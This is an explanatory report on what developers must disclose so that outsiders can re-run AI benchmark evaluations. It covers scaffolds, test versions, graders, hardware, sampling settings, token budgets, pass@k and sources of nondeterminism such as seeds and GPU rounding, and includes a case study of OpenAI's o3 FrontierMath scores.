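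We can't tell from one extreme result how much scaffolds usually matter, but Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) provide a broader sample in *Harness-Bench*. They built 300 office and software tasks, such as cleaning sales data, with fixed files and fixed rules for marking the finished work. They gave 274 of these to ten models in each of seven scaffolds (which they call harnesses), including Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source OpenCode. Each scaffold kept its own prompts, tools and memory management.

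For nine of the ten models, the best and worst scaffolds differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, ranged from 66.5 to 73.1. For Qwen3.8-27B, a small open-weight model, the gap was 39.2 points. Yao and colleagues ran each model with each scaffold only once. Noise would separate the highest of seven scores from the lowest even if the scaffolds were equally good, so the smaller gaps are probably somewhat inflated.

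The best scaffold also depended on the model. Goose, an open-source agent, gave the highest score of the seven scaffolds for GPT-5.6 Terra and the lowest for Qwen. GPT-5.6 Sol beat the Chinese model GLM-5.3 in all seven scaffolds, but GLM-5.3 in OpenCode (70.3) beat Sol in Codex (69.8). A company could therefore have made its model look better than Sol by choosing which scaffold each model ran in. The size of the difference between scaffolds also depended on the metric. GLM-5.3's average score was only 1.7 points higher in OpenCode than in Codex, but the share of tasks it completed perfectly was 13.5 points higher.

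If the scaffold is public, its name, version and any changed settings may be enough for a re-run. Epoch AI lists Terminal-Bench results by combination of model and agent for this reason. It adds that some of these agents set or adjust the model's reasoning effort in ways an evaluator can't correct. A developer that reports its effort setting may therefore not know what effort the model used. If the scaffold is private, outsiders need its code, or at least its prompts, tools and rules for managing memory.

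### The edition of the test

When test creators correct mistakes, scores can change as much as they do with a new model. FrontierMath is a set of difficult, mostly unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI maintains. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the corrected edition of 12 June fixed 135 problems and removed 12, or 42% of the original 350 in total. Scores rose and rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of Epoch AI's announcements.

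The effect can be large on Tier 4, the hardest part, which shrank from 50 problems to 43. If a model had solved 20 of the 50 (40%) and failed all seven of the removed problems, its score would rise to 20 out of 43 (47%) with the same answers. Each of the 12 corrected Tier 4 problems could add another 2.3 points if the model had answered it correctly but the old answer key was wrong.

The date of the edition isn't always enough, because the set-up around the questions also changes. Epoch AI gives its whole FrontierMath evaluation a version number, and *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists the changes between versions. Version 1.1.0 gave models ten times as many tokens. Version 1.1.1 allowed 2% of the problems in a run to fail for technical reasons. The next two versions updated Inspect, and version 1.1.4 fixed two faulty Tier 4 problems.

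Terminal-Bench adopted a more informative, three-part version number with version 4.0 in 2026. A change in the first part means evaluators need to re-run the test, for example because the tasks or the available memory have changed. A change in the second means only the grader has changed, so evaluators can re-grade the stored work. A change in the third means they can keep using the old results. Version 4.0 removed eight tasks, fixed 19 and changed the resources, so it needed a new first number.

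Epoch AI numbers its versions differently. A tenfold increase in tokens would have changed the first part of the version number under Terminal-Bench's system, but Epoch AI changed the second. It changed only the third part for version 1.1.4, even though that fix required new runs on one problem. Its changelog explains both changes clearly, but readers can't tell from "1.1.3" and "1.1.4" alone whether two scores are comparable.

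A developer that ran only part of a test should also say which part. A count such as "477 of 500" lets outsiders correct the denominator, but they need the item identifiers to repeat the run. If the items are private, the developer can usually publish their identifiers without revealing the questions.

### The grader

Suppose a model answers 400 questions correctly on the 500-question test. A strict grader that rejects 5% of the correct answers for their format gives a score of 76%. A lenient grader that accepts all the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones gives 82%. Outsiders using these two graders on the same 500 answers would therefore get scores six points apart.

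Grading programs need a version number for the same reason the rest of the harness does. One of the two FrontierMath problems that Epoch AI fixed in January 2026 had a faulty grader. Regrading the stored answers gave five models, including GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5 Pro, credit for that problem. Each of the 48 private Tier 4 problems is worth 2.1 percentage points.

When the grader is a language model, outsiders need its identifier, prompt and settings. Inspect's documentation has an example in which a model decides whether two mathematical expressions are equivalent. The prompt asks for a yes or no, and the full version adds a few worked examples. Those examples could easily determine how the model grades borderline cases, such as whether a rounded decimal counts as equivalent to a fraction.

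A model used as a grader can also become unavailable. The grader in another of Inspect's examples is Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google no longer offers to new users. Developers could reduce this risk by using an open-weight grader, or by having people check a sample of the grades so that outsiders know how accurate a replacement grader has to be.

### The computing environment

Unlike a multiple-choice test, an evaluation in which an agent installs software and runs programs depends on how much memory the evaluator's computer has. Anthropic measured this effect in *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), after finding that strict memory limits were killing tasks in its Terminal-Bench runs. It ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the same Claude model, harness and tasks at six resource levels, from a strict limit at the recommended amount to no limit. The score was 6 percentage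 points higher without a limit than with the strict one, a statistically significant difference.

Between the strict limit and three times the recommended resources, the share of tasks that failed for infrastructure reasons fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score didn't change by more than chance, because most of the tasks that crashed would have failed anyway. Above three times the recommended amount, infrastructure failures fell by only another 1.6 points, but the score rose by almost 4 points because the extra memory let the agent use methods that it otherwise couldn't. On a task that involved fitting a statistical model, for example, some models began by installing a large set of Python libraries. With little memory, the installation crashed before they had written any code. Other models wrote the mathematics from scratch, without the libraries.

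The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added 1.54 points. Anthropic saw an effect in the same direction in several of its own models but hadn't rigorously tested other companies' models. It recommends that evaluators specify both the resources a task is guaranteed and a higher limit at which the system kills the task, because using one number for both leaves no room for brief spikes in memory use. It also advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps under 3 points unless the configurations match. Terminal-Bench's maintainers used Anthropic's method to set the resources for version 4.0 and gave every task an eight-hour time limit, which frontier models rarely reach.

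The environment also includes software libraries and machine speed. Epoch AI's FrontierMath prompt lists the exact versions of the eight Python libraries the model may use besides the standard ones, such as `sympy==1.13.3`. It also limits each program to 30 seconds on "typical commodity hardware for the year 2025". An outsider can install the same libraries but has to guess the hardware, and a program that takes 28 seconds on one machine may take 35 on another and exceed the limit.

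Unreliable connections can also lower a score. When Epoch AI ran a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro on FrontierMath, requests for 21 of the 290 problems still failed after at least ten attempts, and Epoch AI marked those problems wrong. The model scored 10%. Because Epoch AI published the number of failures, readers can work out that without them the score would have been between 10% and about 17%.

### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

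A dispute over o3 involved several of these differences. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved 25.2% of FrontierMath, as The Decoder reported. Other models had solved about 2%. OpenAI's funding of the test became public the same day, and Fortune (2025) later wrote of a "benchmarking scandal". On 18 April 2025, Epoch AI published its own results for the released o3, which scored about 10%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*.

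| | OpenAI, December 2024 | Epoch AI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A version from before release | The released o3 |
| Scaffold | OpenAI's own | Epoch AI's own, with a Python tool |
| Compute | "Aggressive", in OpenAI's words | A fixed limit on tokens |
| Problems | Possibly 180, from November 2024 | 290, from February 2025 |
| Score | 25.2% | About 10% |

Epoch AI said the explanation might be that OpenAI had used a more powerful scaffold, more compute or a different set of problems. The model had also changed. Candid.Technology reported that Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimised the released version for cost and usefulness.

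The problem set probably wasn't the main reason for the gap between the two scores. Epoch AI's 10% corresponds to about 29 of its 290 problems. Even if the later edition still contained all 180 older problems, all 29 solved problems were among them, and o3 would also have solved the ten public problems that Epoch AI left out, the score would be 39 out of 180, or 22%, still below OpenAI's 25.2%. No whole number of solved problems out of 180 gives 25.2%, so OpenAI either averaged several runs or used a different number of problems.

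The evidence that compute explains the gap is stronger. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said at the announcement that o3 got over 25% in "aggressive test-time compute settings", according to a TechCrunch article republished by Business Ghana. OpenAI's December results also included a lower-bound score in line with Epoch AI's later finding. If both December scores came from the same model, extra compute could explain most of the gap without any change to the model. Epoch AI also set a fairly tight token limit, presumably about 100,000 per problem for o3. In November 2025 it raised the limit tenfold, to a million, because models were increasingly running out.

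A similar gap appeared with a smaller model, o3-mini. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* points out that OpenAI reported the model solving over 32% of FrontierMath on the first attempt with a Python tool, while it scored 11% with Epoch AI's scaffold. OpenAI is unlikely to have picked the best of many answers, since it reported first attempts. The scaffold, the amount of reasoning and the problem set are all plausible causes, but nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much each contributed.

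Epoch AI could check the effect of the problem set without running o3 again, by recalculating its score on only the older problems. To test the other possible causes of the 15-point gap, it would have needed OpenAI's scaffold and compute settings. It could then have changed one thing at a time on the released o3 and measured how much the gap narrowed. That will no longer be possible once OpenAI shuts the model down in December 2026.

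## Which sampling settings and budgets must be stated?

OpenAI described the settings behind o3's 25.2% on FrontierMath only as "aggressive", which is too vague for an outsider to reproduce. To re-run an evaluation, an outsider needs the values of the sampling parameters, such as temperature, and of the budgets, which limit how much work the model can do on each item. Users can no longer change most sampling parameters on the newest frontier models, but changing the budget now shifts some scores by more than ten points.

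### Temperature, top-p and top-k

Before it writes a token, the model gives every possible next token i a raw score z_i, called a logit. Software then turns the logits into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature. A low temperature widens the gaps between the scores, and a high one narrows them. Suppose the only possible tokens are A, B and C, with logits of 2, 1 and 0.

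| Temperature | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

The formula would divide by zero at a temperature of 0, so software treats that setting as an instruction to take the most likely token, A. (Answers can still vary a little, because of how providers process requests.)

Top-k keeps only the k most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities. With a top-k of 2 and a temperature of 1, A gets 73.1% and B gets 26.9%. Top-p keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. A top-p of 0.9 keeps only A and B at a temperature of 1, because their probabilities add up to 91.0%. At a temperature of 2, they add up to only 81.3%, so it keeps C too.

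That calculation applies the temperature first. In an example from Firebase, Google's platform for app developers, the top-p cut seems to come first, and the temperature then affects only the choice among the remaining tokens. In that order, C would drop out at every temperature. Two people can therefore use the same temperature and top-p and still sample differently if their software applies the two settings in different orders.

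### Which models still accept these settings

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells users to remove temperature and top-p from any request with reasoning on. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol can't run with reasoning off, so their users can't set temperature. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models accepted either temperature or top-p, but not both. The later Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 return an error for any non-default value of temperature, top-p or top-k.

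Newer Gemini models accept temperature, top-p and top-k but ignore them without an error or warning, according to EvoLink, a company that resells access to models. This is worse for re-runs than an error, because the person running the evaluation may not notice. A sample request for Gemini 3.5 Flash in Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* sets the temperature to 0, top-p to 0.95 and top-k to 20. Someone who put a newer model's name into that request could get normal answers and report a temperature of 0 without knowing that it had no effect. The software developer Schmalbach points out that a successful call doesn't show that the settings still have their intended effect.

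Intermediaries can apply their own rules to these settings. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models, ignores the three parameters for Claude Sonnet 5. Until 22 June 2026, it also ignored its main reasoning-effort setting for Claude 4.6 and newer models. Before that date, an outsider who used the setting to request low effort presumably tested the model at its default effort.

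If the provider fixes the sampling parameters, the developer can simply say so, because outsiders who use the same interface will get the provider's values. If the developer tested the model with internal settings that customers can't choose, it should give the values and say that the public can't match them. For open-weight models, the developer should give the actual values, because anyone who runs the model can choose their own.

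### Reasoning effort

Reasoning effort matters more for these models, as Astra's 45-point range on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness shows. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both offer five levels, from low to max. Sol defaults to medium and Opus 5 to high, so "default effort" is not a useful label in a table comparing them.

The same label can also stand for different amounts of work. Anthropic changed how many tokens each level gets between Opus 4.7 and Opus 5, and it advises users to test the levels again. *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* (Basu Mallick and Schmid, 2025) describes Google's version of the setting as controlling the maximum depth of reasoning. Defaults can change too. A request that doesn't mention thinking gets an answer with extended reasoning from Opus 5 but not from Opus 4.8.

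The average number of output tokens per question is a good check on the label. OpenAI's API returns the number of reasoning tokens with each response, so the developer can report this average with almost no effort. If the developer averaged 12,000 tokens per question and the re-run averages 4,000, the outsider knows before looking at the score that the set-ups differ.

### When the output limit cuts off answers

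The output limit caps the number of tokens in one response. For OpenAI's and Anthropic's reasoning models, it covers the hidden reasoning as well as the visible answer. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a model that reaches the limit returns a response with the status "incomplete", possibly before it has written any visible text. If there is no visible text, the harness will usually mark the question wrong.

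OpenAI recommends that users reserve at least 25,000 tokens when they start experimenting. Anthropic recommends in its guide starting at 64,000 for Opus 5 at its two highest effort levels, and the model can produce up to 128,000. But a code example in the same guide sets a limit of 16,000 at the second-highest level, and an outsider could easily copy it.

Suppose the developer ran the 500-question test with a limit of 128,000 tokens and got its 400 correct answers, but didn't publish the limit. An outsider runs the test with a limit of 16,000. The model needs more than that for 60 of the questions, 35 of which it answered correctly for the developer. All 60 now count as wrong, so the score falls from 80% to 73%, or 365 out of 500. The outsider might conclude that the developer exaggerated by seven points. Most of the lost answers are to hard questions, because models reason longer on those.

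Counting the cut-off answers helps the outsider explain the gap. Without cut-offs, the outsider's score would be between 73% and 85%, a range that includes the developer's 80%. The developer should therefore publish both its output limit and the number of answers that reached it. If it doesn't, and its own limit was too low, outsiders with a higher limit would get a higher score than it reported.

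### How scores rise with the budget

An agent produces many responses in one attempt, so the budget for the whole attempt matters too. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026) describes hacking tests with unusually large budgets. UK AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and the security company Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. In UK AISI's tests, each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. For about 8% of the tasks, models succeeded only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

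UK AISI gives the example of a model that might score 5% with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is 4.6 doublings of the budget, so each doubling would add about 5.4 percentage points. An outsider who used half the developer's budget would score more than five points too low, even if everything else matched. UK AISI cautions that it ran too few attempts to estimate the success rates precisely. But *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found the same pattern on two simulated networks, with no sign of a plateau.

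*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this holds outside hacking. It gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI much larger budgets than usual on five tests, including Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields), SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) and HealthBench (medical conversations).

| Test | Typical budget, in tokens | Larger budget, in tokens | Average gain, in points |
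|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains are rough estimates, because they varied a lot between models and the FrontierMath result rests on only 12 problems. McFadyen and colleagues also let the models submit up to 999 answers per attempt and gave credit if any was correct, so some of the gain came from extra guesses. On HealthBench, by contrast, a budget over 600 times as large made almost no difference.

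The starting budget matters as much as the size of the increase. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a blog post about the same research, reports that larger budgets raised performance on Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%. The post starts from 1 million tokens, while the table starts from the largest budgets in common use. Both can be right if most of the improvement comes at lower budgets.

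Token budgets also affect estimates of how long a task a model can handle, measured by the time a skilled person would need. At the current frontier, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases the length of hacking task that a model completes 80% of the time from about 2 hours to about 14 hours. UK AISI gives the longest task in the suite as 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation. The estimate still clearly rises with the budget, and a developer could make a model look several times less capable by setting a tight limit.

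McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting the score at a range of budgets. A re-run needs only one budget, but scores at several would let outsiders with less money check a result. A developer that ran a test with 10 million tokens can work out the score at any smaller budget from the number of tokens the model had used when it solved each task. An outsider who can afford only 1 million tokens could then compare their result with the developer's score at 1 million. This works as long as the model doesn't adjust its token use to a stated budget. Full-size runs can be affordable too. UK AISI's attempts at 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average, so five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost around $3,550.

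### What the limits count

A token budget is ambiguous unless the developer says which tokens count. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 tokens in each of 100 turns, and the harness resends the whole history each turn. The agent writes 100,000 tokens, but the total including input is about 5 million. McFadyen and colleagues count input, output and reasoning tokens together. The developer should also say whether the budget includes tokens used by subagents, since OpenAI trained Astra to divide work among them.

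Limits on turns, time and money allow different amounts of work for different models. McFadyen and colleagues estimate that 250 turns on SWE-Bench Pro can use about 16 million tokens. A one-hour limit allows at most 180,000 output tokens at 50 tokens per second and 540,000 at 150. Speed can vary even for one model, since OpenAI sells two faster modes for Astra. At Opus 5's current prices, a $10 limit buys 400,000 output tokens, but a price cut would raise that. If a developer used one of these limits, outsiders need to know the limit and how many tokens the model used under it. They also need to know what happened to calls that timed out. McFadyen and colleagues stopped single calls after 90 minutes and reran those attempts, but another evaluator might count them as failures.

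Long attempts also depend on how the harness manages the context, the text the model can see at once. McFadyen and colleagues' harness replaced older turns with a summary once the context passed 130,000 tokens. Opus 5's context holds a million tokens by default, so an outsider who waited until it was full to summarize would let the model see over seven times as much history. The developer should state when and how the harness shortens the history, and whether the model keeps its earlier reasoning.

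Besides listing the tools a model had, the developer should say whether it had internet access and which API the evaluation used. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that models may search for a test's answers online. The API can limit what a model is able to do. Astra can use tools only through OpenAI's newer Responses API. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can use them through the older Chat Completions API, but only with reasoning off, so a harness built on the older API would test much weaker versions of these models.

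### One attempt or several

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, pass@1 is p and pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model with a 30% success rate on an item therefore has about an 83% chance (1 − 0.7^5) of solving it at least once in five attempts. In majority voting, the evaluator grades only the model's most frequent answer. The table assumes that the correct answer needs at least three of five votes.

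| Chance per attempt | pass@1 | pass@5 | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 83% | 16% |
| 60% | 60% | 99% | 68% |

Voting lowers the weaker model's score and raises the stronger one's. The 16% also depends on the voting rule. If the most common answer wins and the wrong answers all differ, two correct answers out of five are enough, and the model succeeds at least 47% of the time. A developer that uses voting should therefore state the rule, including how it breaks ties.

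Pass@k is a sensible measure when someone can tell which attempt worked, as a programmer can by running tests or an attacker by trying an exploit. It is a poor guide to how often a user will get a correct answer the first time. Ortin (2026), in *SafeLLM4SE*, illustrates this with an invented model that scores 65.8% in one run, averages 32.8% over 100 runs and has a pass@5 of 86.4%. Ortin proposes that evaluators report the number of runs and the rule for stopping. Without a stated stopping rule, a developer could keep adding runs until the average looked good.

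A pass@k score can depend on the number of answers drawn as well as on k. Suppose a model gets 3 of 10 answers right. If the evaluator picks five of the ten at random, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%, because 21 of the 252 possible groups of five contain only wrong answers. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵, which uses the observed 30% success rate, gives about 83%. The first method is correct on average and the second tends to be too low, but a report could call either result pass@5.

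Several submissions within one attempt are not independent, because the model can see its earlier answers and may also be told whether they were correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found that resubmitting added 25.2 points with that feedback and 9.3 points without it. An outsider who knew only that the developer had allowed resubmission could get a score that is off by about 16 points.

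### The fields to state

A question-and-answer test needs the first seven fields below, and an agentic test needs all twelve. The example entries are invented.

| Field | Example entry | Needed for |
|---|---|---|
| Access route | Developer's own Responses API | Both |
| Temperature, top-p, top-k | Fixed by the provider | Both |
| Reasoning effort | High, for the whole run | Both |
| Output limit per response | 128,000 tokens including reasoning; 3 answers reached it | Both |
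| Tools | Python, at most ten runs per question; no internet | Both |
| Attempts and scoring | Four per question, number chosen in advance, averaged | Both |
| Tokens used | 12,000 output tokens per question on average | Both |
| Total token budget | 10 million per attempt, counting input, output, reasoning and subagents | Agentic |
| Turn and cost limits | 250 turns; no cost limit | Agentic |
| Time limits | 8 hours per task and 90 minutes per call; calls that timed out run again | Agentic |
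| Context handling | Summary of older turns after 130,000 tokens; earlier reasoning kept | Agentic |
| Submissions and feedback | Up to three; model not told whether they were correct | Agentic |

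## Do seeds and system fingerprints make a re-run exact, and how close should it come?

Even if an outsider repeats the 500-question test with the right snapshot, harness, sampling settings and budgets, some answers will differ from the developer's, and the score probably will too. Two tools can help: a seed, which makes the random draws behind an answer repeatable, and a system fingerprint, a code the provider uses to identify the serving configuration behind a response. Neither guarantees identical answers, because the model's calculations can come out slightly differently each time. A re-run therefore needs a margin within which two scores count as the same, and we can calculate one for the 500 questions.

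### What a seed fixes

Software that samples from a model gets its random numbers from a formula. The seed is the formula's starting point, so the same seed always produces the same sequence. To draw a token, the software can lay the tokens' probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and check where the next random number falls. If tokens A, B and C have logits of 2, 1 and 0 and the temperature is 1, A covers the line from 0 to 0.66524, B covers it from there to 0.90997, and C covers the rest. A random number of 0.3 gives A, and 0.7 gives B.

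The seed fixes the random numbers used to draw tokens, but not the token probabilities, which the model computes anew in every run. If the random number is 0.66520, the software draws token A when A's probability comes out at 0.66524, but token B when it comes out at 0.66518. At a temperature of 0, the software doesn't draw at random, so the seed has no effect.

Each request also has to get the same random numbers on every run. A server processes many users' requests in a batch, and a request can change places in the batch while the model is still writing the answer. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives each request its own sequence of random numbers, which stays the same wherever the request is in the batch. Otherwise, the same seed could produce different draws.

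Harnesses use seeds too, for example to shuffle answer options or to pick 200 questions out of 500. These steps don't involve the model, so the same seed and software version should reproduce them exactly. A developer loses nothing by publishing such a seed. For a random selection of questions, a list of their identifiers is safer, because the same seed may select different questions in a later version of the software.

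### How a rounding error changes an answer

Computers keep only a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the result can depend on the order of the numbers. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1.00 and seven copies of 0.004. If it goes from left to right, 1.00 + 0.004 = 1.004, which rounds to 1.00. The same thing happens at every later step, so the total is 1.00. Now suppose one processor core adds the first four numbers and another adds the last four. The first core gets 1.00, the second gets 0.016, and the total of 1.016 rounds to 1.02. (The exact answer is 1.028.)

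If this total is token A's logit and token B's logit is 1.01, the model ranks B higher when one core computes the total and A higher when two cores split the computation.

Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large models, switch between such methods depending on how busy they are. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a processor with four rows of numbers to add gives each core complete rows. When there is only one row, it splits that row between two cores so that neither is idle. The rows can belong to different users, so the order of addition for one user's request depends on how many other requests the server is handling.

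*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, finds that a model's answer to the same prompt can change with the other requests its server receives. The common explanation is that GPU cores finish in an unpredictable order, but the calculations that produce an answer normally don't depend on which core finishes first. A GPU can repeat the same matrix multiplication a thousand times and get exactly the same result. A server that received exactly the same set of requests again would return the same answers, but an individual user can't control what other users send.

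Hardware can change the order of addition as well. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of two runs of the same question diverging. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Both runs used a temperature of 0, so the model chose "know" in the first and "have" in the second, then continued two different texts. Yuan and colleagues found that the two leading tokens in reasoning models often have probabilities this close.

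The number format determines how large the rounding errors are. Yuan and colleagues' model ran in BF16, a common 16-bit format that uses only 7 bits for a number's digits, compared with 23 in the 32-bit format FP32.

### How much answers and scores vary

Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". A grader checking Feynman's birthplace might well accept both, so the text can differ without changing the score.

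Atil, Aykent and colleagues measured how much scores vary between runs with the same settings in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024). They ran five models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, ten times on each of eight multiple-choice tasks of 100 to 282 questions, using a temperature of 0 and a fixed seed. On some tasks, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 5% to 15%. With worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o gave the same final answer in all ten runs to 99.6% of the questions in a logic task, but to only half of those in college mathematics. The full text of its responses varied between runs on every mathematics question.

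A 15-point spread could arise by chance on the college mathematics task. The task has 100 questions, and if the model had an even chance of answering each one correctly, the scores from ten runs would typically span about 15 points. Atil and colleagues also report a gap of up to 70%, which Zhao and colleagues repeat as a gap between observed outcomes, but Atil and colleagues calculated it by combining runs. For the model Mixtral, 75% of the mathematics questions were answered correctly in at least one of ten runs, and 3% were answered correctly in all ten. The median run scored 31.5%.

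Yuan and colleagues ran four small open-weight models at temperature 0 on 12 set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests. The table shows the standard deviation of each model's score across the 12 set-ups, in percentage points. AIME'24 has 30 competition mathematics problems and MATH500 has 500.

| Model | AIME'24 in BF16 | MATH500 in BF16 | MATH500 in FP32 |
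|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.2 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.6 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The 9% variation in Yuan and colleagues' abstract reflects the small size of AIME'24 as much as it does the GPUs. The test has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, and a model with an independent 50% chance of solving each one would have a standard deviation of 9.1 points. The model behind the 9% figure varied by only 1.0 point on MATH500, which has 500 problems. The MATH500 figures are a better guide to our 500 questions, though they come from small models, and Yuan and colleagues tested none above 70 billion parameters.

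The effect can also be negligible. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) reports that, at a temperature of 0, answers in its data-processing tasks differed in wording 1% to 7% of the time and in meaning less than 1% of the time. Short answers might explain this, since Atil and colleagues found that models were less consistent when they wrote more. Frontier models that reason for thousands of tokens before answering have far more chances to diverge.

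### What exact repetition costs

Engineers know how to remove most of this variation. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on the GPU, so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short texts, and an improved deterministic version took 42 seconds. Within weeks, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) presented a deterministic mode for SGLang, a widely used program for serving models.

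Later measurements are less encouraging. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a server handling eleven requests, one of which needs a deterministic answer. That request forces the whole batch through the slower kernels and cuts the server's output by 56%. Zhao and colleagues measured losses of up to 74%. Their system keeps most of the fast kernels and pads each batch to a fixed size, which raises output by 15% to 324% over the slower kernels. A commercial provider would still have to give up some capacity for a feature that few customers need. *LLM-42* suggests this is why people mostly use deterministic serving for debugging and verification.

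Zhao and colleagues also limit their guarantee to the same hardware, kernel versions, number format and way of dividing the model among GPUs. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) addresses the harder problem of getting identical results on different types of GPU. Yuan and colleagues instead do the calculations in FP32. Full FP32 doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. As a compromise, they store the weights in 16 bits and calculate in 32, which saves a third of the memory and leaves fewer than 3.4% of answers diverging.

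An exact re-run is therefore realistic for an open-weight model on a simple test, if the developer used a deterministic mode and published the serving software's version, the number format, and the type and number of GPUs. It would prove that the developer got its 80%, but not that 80% is typical of the model, because the original run may have been lucky and an exact re-run would repeat the same score. For that reason, Yuan and colleagues recommend several runs with random sampling, reported with an average and error bars, to anyone with the resources to do them. They recommend FP32 to those who can do only a single run at a temperature of 0.

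### OpenAI's seed and system fingerprint

OpenAI introduced seeds and system fingerprints to its API in November 2023. OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) described a beta feature that let developers get "(mostly) consistent outputs" from two models. The user sends a whole number as the seed with each request, and each response includes a `system_fingerprint` field, which OpenAI (2023) defined as an identifier for the combination of model weights, infrastructure and other configuration behind the response. If the seed, the other request settings and the fingerprint all match, the outputs should mostly be identical.

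A changed fingerprint means that two responses came from different configurations. OpenAI said this could happen because the user changed the request's settings or because OpenAI updated its infrastructure, which it expected to do a few times a year. Users can't tell from the fingerprint which of these happened or whether the change affects scores. Fingerprints are still useful during a run, because if the first 300 answers carry one fingerprint and the last 200 another, an outsider can score the two groups separately. But users can't use an old fingerprint to request the configuration it describes.

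A matching fingerprint also doesn't guarantee identical outputs, because the number of other requests on the server can still vary. Microsoft's *Learn how to use reproducible output (preview)*, which covered the same two features on Azure in 2024, warned that it was "currently not uncommon" for responses to vary even when seed and fingerprint matched. It added that a higher output limit generally makes responses less deterministic, which is a problem for reasoning models because they often need high limits. In more recent documentation, Microsoft still labels the seed a preview feature and promises only a "best effort".

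OpenAI seems to be phasing out seeds and system fingerprints. Its *Advanced usage* guide still explains them for the older Chat Completions API, but OpenAI has archived the 2023 instructions, and its *Create chat completion* page recommends the newer Responses API for new projects. In the OpenAI forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a user reports that the Responses API has no seed setting and that the one in Chat Completions is deprecated. In another thread, *Lack of determinisim even with temp 0 and fixed seed*, a user reports getting an empty fingerprint with every response. Both reports come from users, not from OpenAI. If the first is right, nobody can set a seed when testing GPT-6 Astra with tools, since that requires the Responses API.

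A developer that used a seed or received system fingerprints should publish them, because this takes only one line. But an outsider without them loses very little, since a re-run with all of them would still not have produced the same 500 answers.

### When the provider changes how it serves the model

Rounding errors are about as likely to raise a score as to lower it, so they are harmless on average. But a faulty or cheaper configuration, served under the same model name, can lower the score every time. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists several causes: quantisation (storing the weights with fewer bits), bugs in the serving software, errors in the template that formats conversations, and changes to the provider's configuration. Providers may also offer different context lengths for the same model. The Network warns that evaluators may struggle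 to notice such problems from overall scores.

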